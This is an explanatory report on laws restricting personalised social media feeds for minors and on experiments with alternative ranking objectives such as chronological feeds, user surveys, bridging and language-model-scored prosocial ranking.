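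The company could also add everyone's average answer to "was this worth your time?" with a weight of 2. If the averages were 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, A would lead 1.60 to 1.16. That feed would also be lawful. Both laws would restrict the data used to compute the score, but not the choice between the two objectives.

Restricting the data could still do a lot of good. A girl who lingers on posts about self-harm is shown more of them largely because the system tracks how long she looks. Under these laws, the feed may not use that information without a parent's consent. She could still search for such posts or follow accounts that publish them, but the system couldn't use the time she spent looking at them as a reason to add more. Experiments that switched people to chronological feeds give some idea of what else might change.

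The same wording also covers feeds that respond to what a child says she wants. She can ask either service to block a particular account. But if she presses "not interested" on a sad video and the company responds by showing her fewer sad videos from all accounts, it is using her reaction to an earlier post. Read literally, New York's Act appears to require a parent's consent for that, although Ofcom's code asks large services to do it.

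If a parent consents, the restriction no longer applies, and the company can give the child a personalised feed with whatever weights it likes. New York forbids companies to withhold or degrade the service because a parent has refused, so families can keep the app without accepting the personalised feed. Many children may keep the restricted feed, because most people leave defaults alone, as Meta found when it hid like counts. SB 976 would have required companies to publish each year how many minors had parental consent for an addictive feed, but Judge Edward Davila blocked that requirement in December 2024.

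New York's attorney general finished the detailed rules in July 2026. Large platforms will have to use third-party systems to check ages, and adults will have to pass a check to keep their usual feeds (Vielkind, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, 2026). One vendor can check age from a face scan or from records of where an email address has been used. The rules also ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. They take effect on 25 January 2027 (Kalau, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*, 2026).

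California's feed restriction currently applies only to users a company actually knows are minors. From January 2027, companies must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before providing an addictive feed without parental consent. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that in September 2026 the state also enacted a law barring companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features.

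### Is a ranking protected speech?

If a ranking is the platform's own speech, a state needs a very good reason to restrict it. The Supreme Court came close to deciding whether it is in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform that chooses and arranges other people's posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. But it expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave online. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered.

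California has relied on that gap. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, largely upheld SB 976 against a challenge by the trade group NetChoice. The judges thought that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform, so NetChoice couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. They blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, which they considered content-based.

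Google, Meta and TikTok then sued over their own feeds. In August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block the law for them either. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that he described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the companies appealed and that California filed its defence in October. The state says personalised feeds are habit-forming and cause a range of harms to children.

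The mirror comparison fits part of a ranking formula. A predicted 8% chance that a viewer will comment is a forecast about her, and it's hard to see what opinion the company expresses by making it. But the company chooses the weights. If it also ranks clickbait lower, it applies its own standard, so its feed doesn't fit easily into the category that *Moody* left aside.

This could have the awkward result that the better a platform corrected its ranking by its own standards, the harder it might be for a state to regulate. A feed that only maximised predicted engagement would have the weakest claim to constitutional protection, and the claim would be stronger if the company added its own view of what is worth reading.

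Another argument against the feed laws is based on teenagers' own rights and doesn't depend on whether the platform is speaking. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, believes SB 976 stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users. A 16-year-old who watches astronomy videos would have to search for more or know whom to follow, and a teenager who makes such videos would find it harder to reach her. California can answer that every post remains available and that a parent can restore the recommendations. The burden is therefore much lighter than that of an account ban, but this is little help to a teenager who wants posts about being gay and doesn't want to ask her parents.

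These cases help explain why legislators have written laws about data and accounts instead of ranking objectives. A law that required companies to rank calm posts above angry ones would depend on the posts' content, and judges would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny, but a law about whose data a feed uses can be presented as content-neutral. Lawsuits that treat a harmful design as a defective product are a separate route to change, and some have ended in verdicts against platforms.

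### What people did when pornography sites checked ages

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied the easier test because minors have no right to see such material and the burden on adults was incidental. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, warned at the time that the ruling wouldn't stay limited to pornography, and they regard the Ohio decision as proof. But the Court's reasoning applies less clearly to social media, where minors have a right to see most of what people post.

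These laws have also produced better evidence about behaviour than the social media laws, many of which courts blocked early. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google search data and registered their analysis plan in advance. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of other states whose searches had followed a similar path before the law. They repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices of method to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them.

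Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%. The fall and rise in searches for the two sites are percentages of different starting totals, so they don't cancel out, and the researchers thought total traffic to pornography had probably fallen. But people adapted mainly by moving to sites that didn't check ages.

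Google's figures don't separate adults from children. Many of the people who switched were probably adults who didn't want to show identification, so we can't learn from the study how many 14-year-olds the laws kept out. Search counts also don't measure how many people visited a site or used a VPN, since people can go straight to an address they know and may look up VPNs without installing one.

Substitution should be weaker for social networks that people use mainly to talk to friends. One pornography site can replace another, but a teenager has much less use for an app without her classmates. After Australia's ban, few children moved to other services, and few of those who kept accounts said they had used a VPN.

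Feeds of short videos by strangers are closer to the pornography case. A teenager doesn't need her friends on an app to enjoy its videos, so if New York's rules make TikTok duller for her, she can try a smaller app that ignores them.

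## Does switching off the personalised feed correct the objective?

New York and California require a parent's consent before a minor gets a personalised feed. The European Union and Australia leave the decision to the user, and the British government plans to turn personalised feeds off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Unlike an age limit, all of these measures can stop an engagement formula from choosing a teenager's posts while she keeps her account. But the formula stays the same for everyone who keeps the personalised feed, so how much these measures correct depends on how many people leave that feed and what they see instead.

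### Who has to act

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. An app with a main feed and a separate page of suggested videos therefore needs an option for both. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. The article doesn't specify what the alternative should rank by, and a platform can keep the personalised feed as its default.

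The European Commission has gone a little further for children. Its guidelines ask platforms to assess whether the option without profiling should be the default for minors, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026). A company could do the assessment and still decide against making that option the default.

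| Measure | Who it covers | What someone sees if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Users of very large platforms | Usually the personalised feed |
| Australia, "My Feed, My Way" | Users aged 16 and over, on services the minister names | Depends on rules still under consultation |
| UK plan | 16- and 17-year-olds | A feed without personalisation |

The British plan covers the two years between the coming minimum age and adulthood.

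### What Australia has left to its minister

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act makes online services responsible for keeping their users reasonably safe, and part of it gives users a choice of feed. Albanese and Wells explained in *My feed, My Way*, a September press release, that platforms would notify new and existing users and ask whether their default feed should have personalised recommendations or show only the friends and creators they follow.

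Wells said platforms would also have to respect the user's answer. This matters because an app can have a good tab for followed accounts and still open on recommendations every morning, as GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out.

Very little of this was in the draft law that the government published with the press release. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would let the minister require "specified online services" to provide "specified user empowerment tools", meaning controls over how a service's design features work for the user. It didn't name any services or describe a feed, leaving both to the minister in a legislative instrument, a rule made under the Act that the Senate can overturn. The minister would have to ask eSafety for advice before adding to the bill's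 list of harmful design features, but not before specifying a tool.

The draft would also have let the minister add new kinds of harmful content, but Labor dropped that power after objections from the Greens and the conservative coalition, according to The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026). The power over feed controls remained. The government is consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work, and companies have a 12-month transition before the wider duty takes effect.

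The Greens also won tougher penalties. The maximum fine is now A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Meta, that could be around A$10 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). People who suffer harm will be able to sue companies directly, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports.

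The law doesn't give children under 16 the feed choice, because they aren't supposed to have accounts on the main platforms. The duty still protects them on games, chatbots and messaging apps. A 14-year-old whose account lists her age as 19 would presumably get the same notification as an adult and could switch feeds. A child who watches without an account may have nowhere to save a choice.

Teenagers aged 16 and 17 get the choice and some extra protection. Services must protect under-18s from design features with "negative behavioural impacts", and the draft listed recommender features first among these. The draft defined recommender features almost exactly as the under-16 ban does, so they would include a personalised feed with a better ranking objective.

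It isn't clear what protecting a 17-year-old from a recommender would involve. Companies only have to do what is reasonably practicable, and under the draft they had to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against factors such as cost and privacy. eSafety might conclude that companies should turn recommendations off for teenagers, while a company might argue that a reminder to take a break is enough.

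Adults get the choice of feed. Under the November deal, platforms can also be fined if they fail to protect users from harm caused by addictive algorithms. This may cover adults too, since The Queenslander's report doesn't limit it to children.

Unlike the feed choice, the wider duty could change the ranking objective. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year, and the draft let eSafety order a company that had breached its duty to take specified action. If a platform kept steering a girl towards posts about eating disorders, eSafety could in principle order it to change how it ranked them. But the draft defined a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought it was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the EU's law. A ranking formula that made adults angrier without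 showing them anything on the list of harms would probably be lawful.

### The formula can survive the opt-out

The Australian choice determines whose posts appear in the feed, but it may not determine their order. In *Social media laws*, Rintoul described the alternative as chronological. The government's description mentions only friends and creators the user follows, and GeekRadar notes that this does not specify the order.

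Suppose a user follows the accounts that posted A, the helpful explanation, and B, the provocation, in the earlier worked example. She opts out of recommendations, but the company keeps ranking posts from accounts she follows by predicted engagement. B still scores 0.86 and A 0.30, so she sees B first. The company has stopped showing her strangers' posts but hasn't changed its objective. The minister could prevent this by requiring the followed feed to show the newest posts first, or at least not to use predictions about the user.

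Article 38 leaves room for the formula too, since a platform can comply by showing everyone what is popular.

If the alternative is a true chronological feed, the engagement formula no longer ranks posts for people who choose that feed. This is a more complete change than a content constraint makes, and it's unusually easy to verify because anyone can check the timestamps to see whether the newest posts come first, without the company's code. The company also has no weights to retune in that feed, although it could make the feed slow or hard to find.

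But other people's feeds still affect someone who has opted out. In October 2026, Andrew Leigh, a minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, argued that social media was the biggest driver of the rise in threats against politicians because it "privileges anger". In Treasury Ministers' *Interview with Ross Solly, Canberra Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), he offered the new choice of feed as part of the answer. If he is right about the cause, a politician can't protect herself by switching to a chronological feed, because the people who threaten her may still be using the ranked one. The same is true of a teenager whose classmates copy a dangerous stunt from their feeds. People choosing a feed for themselves have no reason to count the benefit to others, so fewer may switch than would be best for everyone.

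### How many people would switch?

Meta's experience with hiding like counts, described earlier, is the nearest available guide to how many people would use such an option. At the same rates, on a platform with 10 million users, 72,000 people would choose the option if they had to find it, and 3.5 million would keep it if it were the default. Even when Meta hid like counts by default, about two-thirds of people ended up with them visible.

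Fewer people might keep a chronological feed than kept like counts hidden, because losing recommendations changes the app much more. The British default could reach far more teenagers than a setting they have to find in a menu, but if they can turn personalisation back on themselves, most could do so within weeks. A default that needed a parent's permission to change would probably last longer.

Australia's notification should work better than a hidden setting because everyone has to see it, but its effect will depend on its design. A company could offer "posts picked for you" on a large blue button and "fewer posts" in small grey text. It could also ask again every week until the user gives in. Wells said users would be able to make the choice "over and over", which lets them change their minds but also gives companies repeated chances to persuade them.

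The Greens and safety campaigners wanted a stronger rule, under which everyone would start on a feed without recommendations and could opt in to them. The US government objected to this in September. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its concern about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The Australian plan requires neither, since users can keep their recommendations. The British plan for older teenagers is closer to what the US government opposed.

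### What changed for people who switched

The largest experiment with chronological feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly assigned consenting adult users to a mostly chronological feed or their usual one for three months. The chronological groups spent less time on the apps, as described earlier. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from politically moderate friends.

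The researchers found no detectable effect on participants' positions on political issues or on how much they disliked the other side (affective polarisation). This is good evidence that one adult's politics won't change much in three months if only her feed changes. Like the deactivation trials, it is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone switched. It also provides little evidence about the harms that worry parents, such as repeated posts about self-harm.

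A later experiment on X found that the effect of switching feeds depends on the direction of the switch. Gauthier and colleagues, whose results Pisani and colleagues summarise, randomly assigned active users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

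The accounts people followed help explain the difference. X's ranked feed favoured conservative posts and showed more from political activists and less from traditional news outlets. Some people who saw it began following conservative activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, so some of what the ranking had chosen still appeared there.

Any opt-out is seriously limited for existing users because the ranked feed has already influenced whom they follow. Someone who has spent eight years on a ranked feed will have found many of the accounts she follows through it, and a chronological feed will still show her all of them. The British default looks better in this respect, because a 16-year-old opening her first account would choose whom to follow before a ranked feed had influenced her. But many 16-year-olds will already have had accounts, since so many younger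 children get past the current age limits.

### Simulating a switch by everyone

Pisani and colleagues built a simulation to estimate what a switch might do to a whole network. They used Twitter data from Italy between 2018 and 2022, covering posts by prominent politicians and news outlets and the users who retweeted them. Their Exposure-Engagement model first estimates what each user sees, based on how often each politician or outlet posts and what similar users have retweeted. It then estimates whether the user retweets it, based on the user's retweets from the month before. Because these steps are separate, the researchers can change the feed and hold users' behaviour fixed.

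Researchers simulated a chronological feed by letting each user see only the politicians and outlets she had retweeted the previous month, in proportion to how often each was currently posting. They ran the model thousands of times for each month and compared the results with simulations of the ordinary feed.

On average, each user made 1.5 fewer retweets a month, although retweets rose in about a third of the runs. In every run, people spread their retweets more evenly across politicians and outlets. Segregation also fell in every run when everyone switched. Segregation here means how sharply a network of politicians and outlets, linked by shared audiences, divides into separate clusters. When only 10% of users switched, segregation fell in 86% of the runs.

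They also simulated two measures meant to change how people respond to misinformation: short videos about manipulation techniques and prompts to think about accuracy. Both slightly reduced retweeting and barely changed segregation. These measures affected only posts from untrustworthy sources, while the chronological feed affected all posts, so the comparison partly reflects how many posts each one affected.

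The model has a reasonable record on the data it was built for. In 54 of 55 months, it matched users' retweets better than assuming they would repeat the previous month's. Its monthly estimates correlated strongly with the real figures for retweeting (0.86) and for how widely people spread their attention (0.85), and less strongly for segregation (0.61). But these tests covered retweets of politicians and news outlets by very active users, mostly adults, so they don't show that the model would work for teenagers watching dance videos.

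The model assumes that each person views the same number of posts after the switch, whereas Facebook users in the 2020 experiment spent a fifth less time on the platform, so the real loss of engagement would probably be larger. Some of the fall in segregation follows from the design of the simulated chronological feed, which removes the influence of similar users. The finding for 10% of users also depends on choosing them at random. People who choose to opt out may already follow a wider range of sources, in which case their switching would change less.

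Pisani and colleagues also tried adjusting the ranked feed instead of replacing it. They reduced the advantage of accounts that post a lot and gave more weight to what dissimilar users had retweeted. Retweets rose by 3.8 per user per month, attention became slightly more varied and segregation usually fell. A company would find this version much easier to accept than the chronological feed, but it improved variety and segregation only about a tenth as much.

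### What a chronological feed gets wrong

Ranking formulas can also be useful, for example by penalising clickbait and low-quality news. A chronological feed removes any such penalties, which may be why people in the 2020 experiment saw more from untrustworthy sources. A platform can still remove spam and rule-breaking posts before it sorts the rest by time. Borderline posts are harder to handle without ranking, because a filter can only keep or remove them, not place them lower.

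A chronological feed also rewards accounts for posting often. An account that posts ten times a day gets ten times as many places in the feed as one that posts once. In the Italian data, the ranked feed also favoured frequent posters, but less than in proportion to how often they posted. With a chronological feed, a news outlet can get more attention by posting the same story every hour. Recency is a different proxy from engagement, and accounts can exploit it by posting more, though users can at least see who is doing this and unfollow them.

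The biggest difficulty is with video apps that people use mainly to watch strangers. A teenager who follows six accounts on TikTok could finish a chronological feed in a few minutes. She would then have to find more accounts or go back to recommendations, and most people would probably go back. TikTok announced in 2023 that European users who turned off personalisation would instead get a main feed of videos popular in their area and around the world.

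A popularity feed like this still ranks by engagement, so it can favour provocative posts, as the feed built on averages did in the earlier example. But it can't respond to one girl lingering on videos about self-harm, and neither can the feeds that New York and California allow without a parent's consent. The Molly Rose Foundation's comparison of TikTok's recommended feed with popular posts suggests that this limit could help a lot. For the children in most danger, removing personalisation may therefore matter more than changing the objective. Other users would get a duller feed with much the same bias towards provocation.

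Under all of these measures, a user can choose between the company's personalised ranking and something simpler, but she can't keep the recommendations and have them ranked by a different standard. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, calls the option to turn personalisation off a sensible start, but doesn't think chronological order should be the end point. It points to decentralised networks, where people can keep their connections and use a ranking system built by someone other than the platform.

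## How would a platform rank for something other than engagement?

A platform could also keep its personalised recommendations and change what they maximise. Companies and academics have tested several ways to do this, from reweighting the predictions a platform already makes to having a language model judge every post. Most of the benefits have been small, and most of the successes companies have published also increased use.

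### One user with two selves

More engagement can mean less value to users even when a company only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model, which it introduces with an example. A party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in front of her, so the host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she may have been hoping that he would take it away. If she had been eating salad, he would probably have been right to bring more.

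The model splits each user into two selves. A reflective self decides whether to open the app and wants to leave once she has seen enough. An impulsive self reacts to each post and, if the post is tempting, moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to stop. Let v be the average value of a post to the reflective self while she still wants to be there, and W the value of whatever else she could do in that time. After each post, there is a probability q that she still wants more, and a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless. On average:

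value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the posts she wanted to see. The part with p covers the posts she sees after she would rather have left, each of which gives her nothing and leaves her worse off by W.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the company makes its posts more and more tempting.

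| Chance that a post tempts her to continue (p) | Posts per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0, because she stops visiting |

A company that measured only the length of visits would think it was steadily improving until the user suddenly quit. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.91, where she sees 20 posts per visit and gets no net value from them.

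The company could instead have left p at 0 and improved the posts so that she wanted more of them, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93. Her visits would again have grown from 10 posts to 14, but their value would have risen to 14 instead of falling to 6. The company can't distinguish these two cases by the length of her visits.

Kleinberg and colleagues simplify real people by treating the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants, and by assuming she can judge in advance what a visit will be worth. In one of their examples, more tempting posts are also more valuable, so engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. Engagement is therefore a useful signal up to a point, but a company needs other information to know when it has passed that point.

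### Facebook's 2018 reweighting

The quickest way to change a ranking objective is to change the weights on existing predictions. Facebook did this with its 2018 formula. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to reduce passive viewing, which research had suggested was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

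Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions". It gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment or message 30 points, then adjusted the totals for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook saw a reaction emoji as a sign that a post had made more of an emotional impression than a like would show, so an angry face counted as much as a heart. Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note reported by CNN, although Facebook said it had tested several versions and drawn on a large amount of research.

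Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The evidence on whether users were better off is mixed. In surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test from the same year in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. That test is better evidence of the change's effect because it had a comparison group, but the gain was tiny. In a survey of 100,000 people, Facebook found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

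Publishers and politicians adapted quickly. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Both had their own interests to protect, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

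Facebook then reversed parts of the change over several years. In spring 2020 it reduced a boost for civic and health posts that were likely to draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. Staff proposed extending this to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but the head of the team wrote after meeting him, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the company's abbreviation for its new measure). Facebook also cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, and Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes this to evidence that users disliked them. In 2021 it stopped ranking political posts higher for being likely to draw comments or shares.

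The 2018 change replaced one measure of engagement with another as the ranking objective. Managers then judged proposed fixes by whether they reduced the new measure, so that measure became as hard to give up as the old one.

### Asking people about the post they just saw

Surveys can supply information that behaviour doesn't. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how survey answers were added to the ranking of Facebook's short videos. Each day the app asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers, mainly from the engagement predictions that the ranking system already makes. The final score includes this model's output, so videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost and those with a low one move down.

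Meta tested a model that predicts whether a video will match someone's interests on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model is still often wrong. When it predicts a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rule.

Errors like these are hard to avoid because survey answers are so sparse. Meta collects thousands a day, whereas engagement data comes from almost every video watched. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predicted and actual survey answers was typically about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers. A ranking term based on such predictions can improve a feed on average and still be wrong about a particular video for one girl.

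Sparse survey answers are harder to rig than likes, because someone who wants to promote a video can pay people to like it but can't choose who gets the survey. Creators can still learn to make videos that people rate highly for bad reasons. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which people whose feeds ranked posts by engagement formed less accurate beliefs than people with any other ranking tested, but rated their feeds as more "insightful". A platform that ranked posts by how insightful people found them might therefore have kept the feed that produced the least accurate beliefs.

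The wording of the survey question matters too. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions in 18 countries: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Without any survey answers, a model predicting who would come back the next day was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while answers to the other two made no significant difference.

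Bakhshi and colleagues built the question about returning into a live ranking system. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and loses points in proportion to the shortfall if the chance is below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36% and people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. These improvements are real but small, and the researchers say they haven't shown any longer-term value to users.

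But someone who is likely to return doesn't necessarily want to. The user in the two-selves example whose visits are worth only 1 to her still comes back, so she could truthfully answer "very likely" about the videos that keep her there too long. "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to a stated preference. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12% by adding a similar question to its ranking of political posts. A company that chose its survey questions by how well they predicted return visits would have had no reason to keep that question.

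### Aiming for months instead of minutes

Most companies want to know which ranking weights keep people using the service for years, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, there is no agreed way to find out. Testing a set of weights takes a large, long experiment, so a company can test only a few. It could look for patterns in existing data instead, but people who see different posts also differ in other ways.

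Companies can more easily test whether a single change has long-term benefits. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed the quality terms from its ranking, engagement rose at first and later fell.

Retention is still a proxy, although probably a better one than minutes of viewing. In the two-selves model, a user returns whenever a visit is worth more than nothing to her, so the company can infer from her return that a visit has some value, but not whether that value is 1 or 10.

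Companies have tried measuring satisfaction or well-being directly, but Cunningham and colleagues found that even large changes to ranking typically shifted broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Staff at Facebook described measures of how people felt about the company as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. A platform could check once or twice a year that its users were no worse off, but it couldn't use well-being to set dozens of ranking weights.

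### Ranking down hostility and ranking up agreement

Some alternatives score the post itself. Bridging, for example, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of left-leaning readers and 40% of right-leaning readers like one post, while 60% of each group like another. The first has the higher average, 65% to 60%. A simple bridging score would use the lower figure for each post, so the second would rank higher, with 60% to the first post's 40%.

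X uses bridging to choose which Community Notes, which are user-written corrections, to display under posts. In 2020, Facebook found that content with politically mixed engagement tended to be of much higher quality than content that appealed to one side. Bridging is also harder to manipulate than like counts, because a campaign would need to recruit or imitate people on both sides.

Piccardi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has pointed out that until recently only the companies could test such ideas on real feeds. He and his colleagues got round this with a browser extension that reorders posts on X before the user sees them. They tested it on 1,256 American adults during the 2024 election campaign. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the test and is an early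 version of a study that *Science* published in 2025.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of people's feeds. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and left a comparison group's feeds unchanged. In a parallel experiment, it added more hostile posts to feeds. The researchers didn't remove any posts (Stanford University, 2025).

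People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The team estimated that each shift matched about three years of change in American attitudes, but the first figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by nearly 4), but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

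Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test with 9,386 American adults. Their extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once for up to six months around the same election. It assigned each person to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives. The first moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up, and the second also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth showed posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

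In a third trial, researchers built entire feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write their own ranking systems. They assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and constructive posts higher. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

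| Trial | Effect of the alternative on users | Effect on how they used the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, one week on X | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change in the 2024 version; less time and fewer likes in the published one |
| Stray and colleagues, up to six months on three platforms | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20 and X +0.32 minutes a day |
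| Northwestern University, eight weeks on Bluesky | Less toxic content, and more enjoyment after the election than with the engagement feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

All three trials found that a different ranking can reduce hostile content or hostile feelings. The evidence is weaker for bridging in the strict sense, which means promoting posts that both parties value. Of the five rankings Stray and colleagues tested, only two significantly reduced polarisation individually. One moved outrage down and constructive posts up, and the other added news. The bridging ranking had an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

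Users in that trial reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The effect was largest for those who got extra news, even though that ranking was among the best at reducing polarisation. The researchers found no effect on well-being. A regulator who wanted less polarisation might therefore choose a different feed from a parent who wanted a happier child.

All of these rankings depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a good post. Many people would regard one of Piccardi and colleagues' eight features, opposition to cooperation between the parties, as a legitimate political opinion. Requiring four features makes a post unlikely to move down for that reason alone, but it doesn't make the list neutral.

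The experiments also changed too few feeds to affect what people wrote. If a whole platform adopted one of these rankings, politicians might become more constructive, as Stray and colleagues hope. They might also learn to phrase attacks as curious questions, which a language model could easily misclassify as attempts at dialogue.

### Letting users set the standard

A platform could let each user choose the values instead of choosing them itself. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues in which a language model scores posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and people reorder their feeds in real time by the ones they care about. The ranking then depends on what users say they want, and they can change it without retraining the feed through weeks of clicks.

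Language models could also let people describe the feed they want in their own words. Someone could write, "Fewer posts about dieting, but keep my friend's cooking videos," which a settings menu is unlikely to offer as an option. The platform would turn this request into instructions for the model that scores the posts.

It is difficult to get people to ask for a different ranking. Most companies at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. One company had increased a control's use as much as tenfold by making it easier to find. Some participants doubted that people who wouldn't press a button would write out a request in a full sentence. A platform could ask new users a few questions to set up their feeds, but the company's default would still decide the ranking for most people.

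Controls are useful even if few people use them, because a platform can use those people's choices to predict what others would dislike. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to do this, using signals such as clicks on the "x" that dismisses a post. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and ratings of whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3%. Groups can abuse such a system by dismissing or reporting their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much any one person's signals count.

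### What the companies now disclose

The largest platforms still describe their ranking mainly in terms of engagement. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish X's recommendation code and update it every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders can run from start to finish. The basic formula is the same as in 2023, but a model based on Grok now makes the predictions.

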